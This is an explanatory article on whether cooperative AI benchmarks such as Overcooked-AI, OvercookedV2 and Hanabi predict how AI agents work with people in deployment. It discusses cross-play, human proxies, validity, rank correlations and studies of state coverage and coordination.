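# Whether coordination games such as Overcooked predict how people and AI work together

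## Overcooked and other coordination games used to test AI

A coordination game is a simplified task with fixed rules and a shared score, in which players do well only or mainly by fitting their actions together. Researchers use these games to test whether an AI agent, a program that chooses its own moves, can cooperate with people. The best known is Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which players cook and serve meals within a time limit. Coordination games need few resources to run and are easy to score, and papers that report good results in them often mention household robots, self-driving cars and digital assistants as future applications. But a game score alone cannot show how well it predicts performance in those settings.

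### The kitchen and its five layouts

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, kept only onions, dishes and soups from the commercial game. Two cooks move around a small grid. They must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, whoever did the work, so a team with 200 points has served ten soups. At every time step each player picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player (at a dispenser it picks up an onion, at a pot it drops the onion in). Onions and dishes never run out. A game in the original experiments lasted 400 time steps. The players can't send messages, so they can only watch each other.

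Most of the difficulty comes from the floor plan, and Carroll and colleagues designed five. In Cramped Room, the cooks share one pot in a space so small that they easily collide, so much of the skill is staying out of each other's way. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. Strouse and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that it works equally well for both players to go clockwise or both to go anticlockwise. If they go in opposite directions, they block each other. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. A cook can carry every onion the whole way round, but the team does better if one player passes onions across the counter to the other, which not everyone thinks to do.

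Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a separate kitchen. In one, the serving counter is close to the pots and the onions are far away; in the other, the onions are close and the serving counter is far away. The team does best when the player with the closer onions fills the pots and the other delivers. In Forced Coordination, the player on the left has the onions and dishes and the player on the right has the pots and the serving counter, so neither can serve a soup alone.

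Only the Forced Coordination kitchen requires players to cooperate. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) notes that each player in Asymmetric Advantages can cook and deliver without help, and Strouse and colleagues describe Counter Circuit the same way. Teamwork raises the score in those two kitchens, but a capable player will still score some points alone.

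### Why cooperation needed its own test

By 2019, programs had done impressively against human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota. They had mostly learned through self-play, which means training (or testing) an agent with copies of itself. Having trained with few people or none did not seem to hurt them, and Carroll and colleagues argued that this was because the games were competitive. They illustrated the argument with two small game trees. In both trees, the AI moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and their two moves determine the payoff.

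In the competitive tree, the human wants the AI's payoff to be as low as possible, so the AI picks the move with the best payoff against the worst human reply. It goes right, where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points. The human takes the wrong branch, and the AI gets 7 instead.

In the cooperative tree, both players try to maximize a shared payoff. The AI goes left because a perfect partner would then choose the branch worth 8. The human makes a mistake here too, so the pair gets 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

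In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy (one that neither side can improve on by changing alone) is guaranteed a minimum score whatever the opponent does, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge*. Games with a shared score offer no such guarantee, because the value of a move depends on what the partner does next. Carroll and colleagues give a kitchen example. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the AI stands at a pot that still needs an onion. In this layout, the efficient plan is for the human to fetch the onion while the AI delivers the soup. But the human is visibly about to pick up a dish. An AI built to assume an efficient partner also heads for a dish, so both try to deliver the same soup and the pot stays unfilled.

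Mixed teams of people and AI had done well at Dota and at the video game Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues thought the AI's individual skill could explain those wins without any coordination, so they wanted a game in which coordination itself was hard. In their trials, self-play agents scored far worse with an imitation of a human than with copies of themselves. They also scored worse with real people, though the gap was smaller.

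### Self-play, cross-play and strangers

Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who must each choose one of ten levers without talking. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. They can do no better than guess, which earns 0.1 points on average. If matching on one particular lever earns only 0.9 points, two strangers who think it through will both choose that lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. Guessing among the other nine would earn about 0.11. An agent trained in self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself, can by contrast settle on any of the nine better levers and get the full point every time, so it has no reason to choose the 0.9 lever. When Hu and colleagues paired such agents with others from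 separate training runs, they failed entirely to coordinate.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein and colleagues (2021) describe robots that must avoid each other and can learn to swerve left or right. Either habit works perfectly when all the robots share it, but robots from different training runs crash half the time.

Cross-play is the test that exposes this. It pairs an agent with partners that somebody trained separately. If J(A, B) is the average score when agent A takes the first role and agent B the second, then the cross-play score of the pair is

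XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A, B) + J(B, A)].

Researchers usually train one method several times, changing only the random seed (the number that starts off the random choices in training). They then score every pairing of the resulting agents in a table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. A large gap between the two averages means that the agents depend on habits that agents from other runs don't share. This test is called inter-seed cross-play, and Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, call it standard practice. Independent teams would also write their code differently, so they checked whether the test gives a method scores that are too high. For one method in one game, the scores were nearly the same, with pairs from the same implementation averaging 4.89 and pairs from different implementations averaging 4.85.

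These games are meant to measure zero-shot coordination, which is cooperating well with a new partner without practicing together first. Hu and colleagues meant a fairly strict version, in which several designers may agree beforehand on a training method but not on a strategy. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, reserve the term for partners from the same training method and use "ad-hoc teamplay" for partners of any origin, including people. Much of the Overcooked literature uses "zero-shot coordination" for play with human strangers too.

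Researchers use cross-play between programs as a stand-in for tests with people, not as the final goal. Hu and colleagues call it a "cheap proxy" because agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) say that a high inter-seed score is necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination, and that it is still the main number researchers use to compare methods.

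### Hanabi

The other main test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players can see every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the team regains mainly by discarding. The team loses one of its three lives each time someone plays a wrong card. If it loses all three, the game ends with a score of zero; otherwise the team scores one point per card on the piles, up to 25. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs, so good players read more into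 a hint than its literal meaning. For example, if a teammate points out a single red card for no obvious reason, that card is probably safe to play.

That reliance on unstated meaning makes Hanabi difficult for agents that develop their own conventions. Hu and colleagues trained the same type of agent 12 times. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Human players avoid this problem by agreeing on conventions in advance, and the online community hanab.live has written guides to them.

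### Programs that stand in for people

Testing with people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly, so many studies use a human proxy, a program that stands in for a human partner. Researchers usually make one by behaviour cloning, which means recording people playing and training a model to predict a person's next action from the state of the game.

Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games between people for each Overcooked kitchen. They trained one imitator on each half of the recordings. Their agents practiced with the first, and the second was held back to stand in for a person in the final test. The imitators sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck imitator move at random. Dizdarević and colleagues had over 147,000 Hanabi games from hanab.live. They trained imitators on these games and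 then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits.

### What researchers hope for, and what deployment means

Overcooked has become almost the default test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it, and they still test on the five kitchens from 2019. A redesigned game, *OvercookedV2* (2025), has several recipes and an option to limit what each cook can see.

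Scores have risen quickly. Chirra and colleagues gave language models two hours to write and test a program that would play well with strangers. On one OvercookedV2 kitchen, programs from separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points in cross-play, while four earlier methods had averaged 23 or less. In Hanabi, a neural network trained with guidance from such a program scored 21.75 with the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, against 19.70 for the best of the older methods compared. Chirra and colleagues mention robotics and autonomous driving as applications, but warn against taking scores in simulated games as a sign that such programs would work safely or well with people in the real world.

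Other papers describe the hoped-for uses at more length. Zhang and colleagues want a household robot that can help "many different people, in many different homes". In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot in a disaster-response team whose human members keep changing. Dizdarević and colleagues list medical decisions, shared control of cars, and digital assistants. Hu and colleagues' motivating example was cars from different firms that meet in "novel traffic situations on a daily basis".

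All of these would count as deployment, which means that people use an AI system for their own goals, outside a study and with real consequences. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, give two current examples. Vehicles from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have to get past one another on public roads, and in the code editor Cursor, agents built on different companies' models work on the same software. If two agents make conflicting changes there, someone's product breaks. A household robot would also count once a family relied on it to clear the table.

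A paid session of Overcooked does not count as real work with an AI, even though the players are real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 through a similar service, Prolific, at about $19 an hour. The researchers set the players' goal, and no one depended on the soup being served on time.

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) compared possible testbeds for the company Sonalysts, including five variations on Overcooked, with military teams in mind. They wanted to sort the games partly by how much the players depend on one another and partly by "relevancy", meaning how directly the task carries over to the setting where people will use the AI. They found questionnaires that measure players' dependence on one another, on which different raters largely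 agreed, but they found no measure of relevancy.

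## What it means for a game to predict real cooperation

Psychologists also have to ask how well a test carries over to real life, for instance when they use an intelligence test to choose job candidates. AI researchers now borrow the terms psychologists developed for what can go wrong.

### Construct, external and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, for example, a high team score may reflect fast solo cooking and very little coordination. A researcher can discover this problem by studying the game alone.

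External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, self-play agents had trouble working with online players, but they might have more or less trouble with children, or in a larger kitchen. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that randomly give some people access to AI, recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and system. Its list of threats to external validity includes "short artificial tasks that do not reflect real work", which fairly describes Overcooked.

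Predictive validity is how well a score in one setting predicts an outcome in another. To measure it, a company could score ten robots in a game, put each to work in a warehouse, and see whether the robots with higher scores help their human colleagues pack more orders. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines the term similarly for AI agents, as whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

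Measuring coordination and predicting real-world results are different kinds of validity, and a game can have one without the other. A game might measure coordination well but predict nothing about a warehouse where packing depends mostly on how well a robot grips boxes. Or it might predict warehouse results without measuring coordination, because some companies build robots that are better at everything.

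Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense quizzes predict how language models do on other tasks. They gave 23 models four well-known multiple-choice quizzes, four revised versions of them, and eight other tasks that should draw on the same background knowledge, such as recognizing an indirect request. Large models tend to do well on all of these, so the researchers checked whether the quizzes improved on predictions made only from a model's size and its scores in subjects like grammar and mathematics. The quizzes helped clearly with two of the eight tasks, less consistently with four, and hardly at all with the other two. The revised quizzes, which were designed to fix known faults, predicted no better than the originals, so better questions don't necessarily make a test more predictive. The eight tasks were also short multiple-choice tests,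 so even a strong result would not have shown that the quizzes predict performance in deployment.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases can't show how common such failures are, but they do show that a high score doesn't guarantee a system will be useful in practice.

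### The right level or the right order

Researchers who use driving simulators distinguish two ways a simplified setting can match the real one. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, say a simulator has absolute validity when it gives the same values as the road, and relative validity when the values differ but the effects go in the same direction. If drivers take 0.9 seconds to brake in the simulator and 1.2 on the road, the simulator lacks absolute validity for braking time. It may still have relative validity if a phone call slows braking in both.

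A game has absolute validity for a cooperative AI if it predicts the agent's level of success in real use. For example, an agent that completes 80% of its tasks in the game would complete about 80% in someone's home. The game has relative validity if the agent that comes first in the game also comes first in the home. A company deciding whether its robot is good enough to sell needs absolute validity, but a company choosing which of two robots to sell needs only relative validity. Overcooked points aren't much help in predicting the level of success, since nothing in a home corresponds to 200 points.

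For years, researchers measured progress in image recognition with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that when another team collected new photographs in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. In a separate study of 16 models, the ranking was also nearly the same on other image-sorting tasks. This is encouraging for comparing agents in a game, although two sets of photographs are much more alike than Overcooked and a family's kitchen.

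The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. If there are n agents without ties, and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

The table below shows the percentage of tasks that each of five agents completes, using invented numbers. The last two columns show two possible deployment outcomes for the same game scores.

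| Agent | Game | Deployment, first version | Deployment, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 40 | 71 |
| B | 76 | 35 | 75 |
| C | 74 | 30 | 73 |
| D | 72 | 22 | 77 |
| E | 70 | 13 | 76 |

In the first version, every agent keeps its rank, so all the rank differences are zero and ρ = 1, even though the game scores are 46 percentage points too high on average. A buyer who relies on the game scores picks the best agent, but that agent fails at most of its tasks.

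In the second version, the game scores are off by only 4 points on average, but the order is badly wrong. Agents A to E now rank 5th, 3rd, 4th, 1st and 2nd. The squared differences are 16, 1, 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. The buyer picks the worst of the five but loses little, because the worst agent completes only 6 points fewer than the best. Readers therefore need the actual scores as well as the correlation to tell how much a wrong choice matters.

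The choice of agents also affects the result. If the second version included a sixth agent that stood still and came last in both settings, ρ would rise from −0.8 to −0.03. Adding a seventh agent that did even worse in both settings would raise it to 0.36. The game would still be no better at ranking the five agents that anyone would consider using.

### The argument from game score to deployment

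Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion people draw from a score, so a benchmark can support one conclusion but not another. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions that connect it to the score, and checking the weakest assumption first, because one false assumption is enough to undermine the conclusion.

For coordination games, the argument has four premises:

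1. The score measures coordination.
2. Artificial partners rank agents as people do.
3. People behave in the game as they do outside it.
4. What the game leaves out does not change the ranking.

Therefore, the agent that does better in the game will do better in deployment.

More modest conclusions need fewer premises. A study that pairs the agents with human players doesn't need the second premise, because its scores already come from people. It still needs the third, since someone playing a short game for money may not behave as they would at home. The table shows what each conclusion about agents A and B requires, assuming they have played enough games to rule out luck.

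| Conclusion | Tested with artificial partners | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| A scores higher than B with these partners | None | None |
| A would score higher than B with human players | 2 | None |
| A coordinates better than B with human players | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| A will do better than B in deployment | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| A will succeed as often in deployment as in the game | All four, and the levels must match too | 1, 3 and 4, and the levels must match too |

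The first premise matters because it explains why the game result should hold in deployment. If the score mostly reflects fast cooking, the better agent may still do better in deployment, but only if speed also helps there. The fourth premise is the hardest to check because it covers everything absent from the game, from conversation to the consequences of breaking a plate. Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that anyone should use the agent. Freiesleben and Zezulka add separate conditions for that, including whether the score reflects what people value and whether the system is fair to different groups.

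Each premise is probably true only to a degree, and several fairly good approximations can combine into a poor one. Suppose the ranking with artificial partners has a correlation of 0.7 with the ranking with human players, which has a correlation of 0.7 with the ranking in deployment. If a and b are these two correlations, the correlation between the ranking with artificial partners and the ranking in deployment must lie between ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]. Here the range is −0.02 to 1, so those two rankings could be uncorrelated.

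### How much a correlation can show

A study that measured the same agents in the game and in deployment could skip the four premises and report the correlation directly. It would need a good number of agents, though. To see how uncertain a correlation r is, statisticians first convert it with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

They then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3) and convert the two results back into correlations. This gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of true correlations that fit the data. (For rank correlations the method is only approximate.)

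For a correlation of 0.6, z is 0.693. With 10 agents, the margin is 0.741, so the interval for z runs from −0.048 to 1.434, and the interval for the correlation is about −0.05 to 0.89. The game might predict cooperation in deployment very well or not at all. With 41 agents, the interval for the correlation narrows to about 0.36 to 0.77, which excludes zero, but the relationship could still be modest or strong.

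These calculations assume that the agents are independent. Ten copies of one method, trained with different random seeds, provide less information than ten different methods. Gevers and Daelemans had a similar problem because their 23 models came from only six families, so they left out one family at a time and predicted its results from the other five.

Noise in the measurements causes a different error, which is to make a correlation look too weak. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the agents, with luck accounting for the rest. If an agent plays only a few games, or works with only a few families, its reliability will be low. On average,

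observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the square root of the product of their reliabilities is also 0.5, so even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.14 would then imply a true one of about 0.28.

That correction is easy to misuse. It doubles the uncertainty along with the correlation. With 41 agents, an observed correlation of 0.14 has an interval of about −0.18 to 0.43, which the correction widens to −0.35 to 0.86. It also estimates how well a noise-free game score would predict deployment, but people choosing an agent have only the noisy score. They should correct only for noise in the deployment measure, which gives about 0.20. It is better to reduce the noise by collecting more data. Playing four times as many games would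 raise the reliability of the game score from 0.5 to 0.8.

A high correlation is also less impressive when the two settings are nearly the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging leaderboards for AI agents by how well an agent's rank on the tested scenarios predicts its rank on new ones. In the mildest version of this test, the new scenarios are a random part of the same benchmark that was held back. According to the paper, passing this version shows very little, but failing it is "damning". Groeger and Murphy, for example, found that their two driving simulators largely agreed with each other but had little relation to how an expert judged the same drivers on the road.

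### When a game need not resemble the real world

Some experiments are artificial on purpose. In a 1983 article in *American Psychologist*, Douglas Mook argued that critics who call a laboratory experiment unrealistic often misunderstand its purpose. Researchers may want to know whether a theory correctly predicts what happens in the laboratory, or whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does elsewhere.

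Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, defends this view with the example of a wet road. Someone who thinks it has rained could check the leaves at the top of a tall tree. Leaves look nothing like a road, but they are better evidence than another wet street, because a street might be wet from cleaning. Chow contrasts this with early agricultural research, where the experimenter tries a fertilizer on a plot in order to recommend it to farmers, so the plot does have to resemble the farms.

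Coordination games can serve either purpose. Overcooked was a reasonable place for Carroll and colleagues to test their theory about agents that expect a perfect partner, even if robots never do similar work. The lever game of Hu and colleagues needs even less realism, because a single example can show that self-play can produce agents that fail to coordinate with each other.

Such a test has limits, however. Sitzia and Sugden's *Implementing theoretical models in the laboratory* examines an experiment based on a well-known economic model of why shops hold sales. The experimenters copied the model's market in the laboratory and had people make the decisions. Sitzia and Sugden argue that this tested a general assumption about rational choice, common to many economic models, but did not show whether the model explains sales in real shops. Similarly, an Overcooked experiment can support a general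 claim about self-play without supporting any particular claim about household robots.

Mook's defence doesn't cover a benchmark whose scores people use to choose an agent or to predict how well it will work in homes. Using scores this way is the fertilizer case, and it needs all the premises that apply.

Many papers make a claim somewhere in between, such as that a new training method improves cooperation with people. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, offer a defence that fits these claims better. They argue that most economic experiments aim to find the direction of an effect, and that its direction carries over to the world outside the laboratory more easily than its size. The size carries over only if the effect is proportional to its cause and independent of the other conditions. The direction carries over as long as more of the cause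 always pushes the outcome the same way and no difference between the laboratory and the outside world reverses it. They see little disagreement on this point between defenders of laboratory experiments and the best-known critics.

Laboratory results sometimes reverse in the field, and Kessler and Vesterlund describe two cases. The first involves charity auctions in which everyone pays their bid, including the losers. These raised more money than other methods in the laboratory but did worse in the field, because real donors could decline to take part and many did. The experimenters had assumed that everyone would bid. Similarly, an Overcooked player can't switch the AI off and cook alone, so a method that helps players might not help people who are free to stop using the AI.

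The other reversal involves Dutch auctions, where the price falls until somebody buys. They raised less money than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory but more in a field study. A later laboratory experiment reproduced both results by changing only how fast the price fell. Researchers can test the fourth premise in the same way, by adding a feature of real cooperation that the game lacks and seeing whether the ranking changes.

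The argument that a game can predict the direction of an effect is more convincing for one large effect than for a whole leaderboard. Ranking ten agents involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and where two scores are close, a small difference between the game and real cooperation could reverse their order.

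## Whether a high score shows coordination

The argument that game scores predict how AI will work with people in deployment first assumes that the score measures coordination. Researchers have found two ways this assumption can fail in Overcooked. Two agents with compatible plans can score badly if one gets stuck in a situation it never met in training, and two agents that ignore each other can score well if each is a good cook.

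### The Button Game

*OvercookedV2*, by Gessler and colleagues, lists three reasons why an agent might do well with a copy of itself and badly with a stranger. Training may have gone poorly. The two agents may have habits that clash, like robots that swerve to opposite sides. Or the agent's strategy may be good but brittle, working in the situations a copy creates but failing in slightly different ones. The researchers count only the clash of habits as a true coordination problem, and they invented a small game to show how easily brittleness can be mistaken for one.

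In the Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs in front of Bob. If we number the buttons and bulbs from 0, button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. So whichever button Alice presses, an even bulb means a cat and an odd bulb means a dog. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

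Alice and Bob have nothing to agree on, yet pairs trained in self-play failed with new partners. If one Alice always presses button 3, her Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 and learns what those two mean. When another Alice presses button 1, bulb 2 or 3 lights up, and Bob hasn't learned what either means. Gessler and colleagues trained ten such pairs, then trained one more Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. That Bob had seen every bulb and guessed correctly with all ten of the other Alices.

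### Practice in other teams' situations

Overcooked agents seemed to have the same weakness. In Cramped Room, when people left plates on several counters, some published agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they could still have made soup.

To find out how much of the trouble with strangers came from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues changed where practice games begin. A state is a complete snapshot of the game, including where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is on every counter. Their method, state augmentation, works like this:

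1. Start ten agents with different random seeds.
2. Have every pair of agents play some games together, without learning from them.
3. Save every tenth state from those games in a shared pool.
4. Train each agent in self-play as usual, but start each practice game from a state picked at random from the pool.
5. Empty the pool and repeat from step 2, ten times in all.

The agents get the same total amount of practice as in ordinary self-play, and they never train with one another as partners. They only practice continuing from situations that other pairs reached. The table gives their average scores with copies of themselves and with the other nine agents.

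| Kitchen | Ordinary: copies | Ordinary: others | Gap | Augmented: copies | Augmented: others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

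(The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, agents that had trained only with themselves already did about as well with unfamiliar partners trained the same way, so cross-play in those two kitchens can't show whether a method helps agents work with unfamiliar partners. In the other three kitchens, cross-play scores rose a lot, and no pairing failed completely any more.

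### What the remaining gaps mean

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong in Forced Coordination, where state augmentation shrank the gap by 87%. But it shrank the gap by 58% in Counter Circuit and by only 40% in Coordination Ring, which seems inconsistent with the claim that it nearly closes the gap in every kitchen.

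The remaining gaps are large partly because the agents also got better at playing with their own copies. In Coordination Ring, the self-play score rose from 214 to 269 because some agents discovered faster strategies worth around 300 points. Comparing the new cross-play scores with the old self-play scores is too generous to the method, because if the agents have become better cooks, their cross-play scores should rise even if their habits clash as much as before. By that measure, the method closed 86% of the gap in Coordination Ring, where the new cross-play score of 198 is only 16 points below the old self-play score, and 78% in Counter Circuit.

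Unequal skill doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring either. When paired with their own copies, about half of the augmented agents still scored around 200 to 220, roughly what ordinary agents did. A fast agent paired with a slow one should score at least that much unless they get in each other's way, but the average across pairings was 198. Agents from clockwise and anticlockwise teams block each other in this kitchen, so clashing habits could plausibly explain some of the gap. In Counter Circuit, which is bigger, the agents may just not have practiced in enough of the possible states.

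Another difficulty with the experiment is that all ten agents draw their starting states from one pool, which they filled together. If most of the games in the pool went clockwise, all ten would get more practice at going clockwise, and might come to share that habit without ever having trained together. Gessler and colleagues argue that separate training prevents shared conventions, but it may not do so when the agents share a pool. A cleaner test would give two groups of agents separate pools and then pair agents across the groups.

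State coverage is clearly a large part of what ordinary Overcooked cross-play measures, though the share differs by kitchen. It's useful to measure, because people leave plates in odd places and a robot that freezes when they do doesn't help them. Gessler and colleagues also accept in an appendix that Overcooked was a challenging test with partners of varied skill and strategy, who create more unfamiliar situations than agents trained by one method. But a designer could fix an agent's trouble with unfamiliar situations by training it in more of them, without making it any better at working out what its partner intends.

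### An earlier test for brittle agents

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had already found that average scores could hide brittleness. They adapted the unit tests that programmers write to check that a piece of code handles one awkward case correctly. In each test, they put an agent in an Overcooked situation where the right move was obvious to a person, and they ran each test 50 times.

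Some tests covered unusual states, such as a finished soup sitting on a counter that the agent had to deliver. Others covered unusual partners, such as one that insisted on delivering its soup while the agent stood in the way. A third group required memory. For example, the partner might have stopped moving, perhaps because the player had left the keyboard. The agent could tell only by remembering the last few moments, and then had to take over the partner's work.

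No agent that had learned by trial and error scored above 65%. A program that planned its moves using hand-written rules got 86% on the unusual states and 95% on the unusual partners. It also got 75% on the memory tests despite having almost no memory, so an agent could evidently pass many of those tests without remembering anything.

Knott and colleagues also tried starting practice games from states that had come up in games between people. The agents then did better on the unit tests, but their average score with a set of 20 artificial partners stayed the same or fell. Comparing average scores would have given no reason to choose the training method that made agents more robust. The researchers had first tried to measure robustness with real players, but people varied so much that they would have needed a very large sample. Any modest user study has the same problem with rare situations.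 A failure that happens once in a thousand games probably won't appear among 60 players, but it will appear often once a million people use the product.

### What OvercookedV2 adds

In the original game both cooks can see everything, so neither has information the other needs. In the redesigned game each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. There are several ingredients, and an indicator shows which recipe the team must cook. In many layouts only one cook can get close enough to read the indicator.

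The game also chooses the recipe at random and, if the experimenter wishes, the cooks' starting positions. Without this randomness, hiding things would make little difference, because two agents could memorize one good sequence of moves and play it without looking at anything.

Gessler and colleagues built three types of kitchen around this, with a simple and a harder version of each:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook can read the recipe and the other has to cook it. The first can press a button that shows the recipe to the other for a short time, at a small cost in points. Agents in self-play tend to avoid the cost by inventing a code, such as leaving an ingredient on a certain counter, which means nothing to a stranger.
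- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks get a signal when they deliver the right dish. They can try out a code, see whether it worked, and settle on a meaning during the game. No fixed strategy will do, because the other player may have started with a different code.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor a signal. A cook who knows the recipe has to show it by starting to cook, and the partner has to understand.

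In the experiments, players lost 20 points for serving a wrong dish. Without this penalty, a cook with access to all the ingredients could have scored points while ignoring the partner, by alternating between the two possible recipes and being right half the time.

State augmentation did not solve the problem in the new kitchens. In the simple version of Test-Time Protocol Formation, augmented agents averaged 161 points with copies of themselves and −55 with one another, so strangers lost more points than they earned. In the harder version of Grounded Coordination, the averages were 165 and −16. Augmentation did help considerably in the simple version of Demo Cook, where it raised cross-play scores from 36 to 112, so even some of the new kitchens partly test whether agents can handle unfamiliar states. Two methods designed for new partners also did poorly. The coding agents of Chirra and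 colleagues now have the highest cross-play scores in all six kitchens, so the game is no longer unsolved.

A high cross-play score in these kitchens is better evidence of coordination than one in the 2019 kitchens, because a team can't keep serving the right dish unless information gets from one cook to the other. But most published results on cooperation with people come from the 2019 kitchens, some of which let a good cook score alone.

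### Counting useful handovers

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured coordination separately from the score. They describe every action by what must be true before a player can take it (its preconditions) and what it makes true (its effects). Two actions are interdependent if they belong to different players and the effects of the earlier one are among the preconditions of the later one. If player j acts at time t and player i acts k steps later, the condition is

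add(action of j at t) ⊆ pre(action of i at t + k),

where "add" stands for the facts that become true and "pre" for the facts that the later action needs.

This example from Counter Circuit uses invented times. The green cook is on the side with the onions, and the blue cook is near the pots.

| Time | Action | Must be true before | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Green puts an onion on the central counter | Green holds an onion; the counter is empty | An onion is on the counter |
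| 46 | Blue picks it up | An onion is on the counter; Blue's hands are empty | Blue holds the onion |
| 52 | Blue puts it in the pot | Blue holds the onion; the pot has room | The onion is in the pot |

The actions at times 40 and 46 are interdependent because Green supplied the onion that Blue needed. Blue performed the actions at both 46 and 52, so those two are not interdependent.

To count as constructive, the exchange must also help with the goal, so the onion has to end up in a soup that the team was supposed to make. If Blue puts the onion back and Green picks it up again, the exchange is non-constructive. If Blue never touches the onion, Green has tried to cooperate but Blue has not accepted.

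Forced Coordination requires cooperation in this sense, while Counter Circuit makes it optional. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students to play in these two kitchens, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. The students played with four published agents, COLE, FCP, HSP and MEP, all trained with varied groups of artificial partners. The table shows the average results. "Ignored" is the share of the human players' attempts that the agent did not take up.

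| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Useful handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Useful handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
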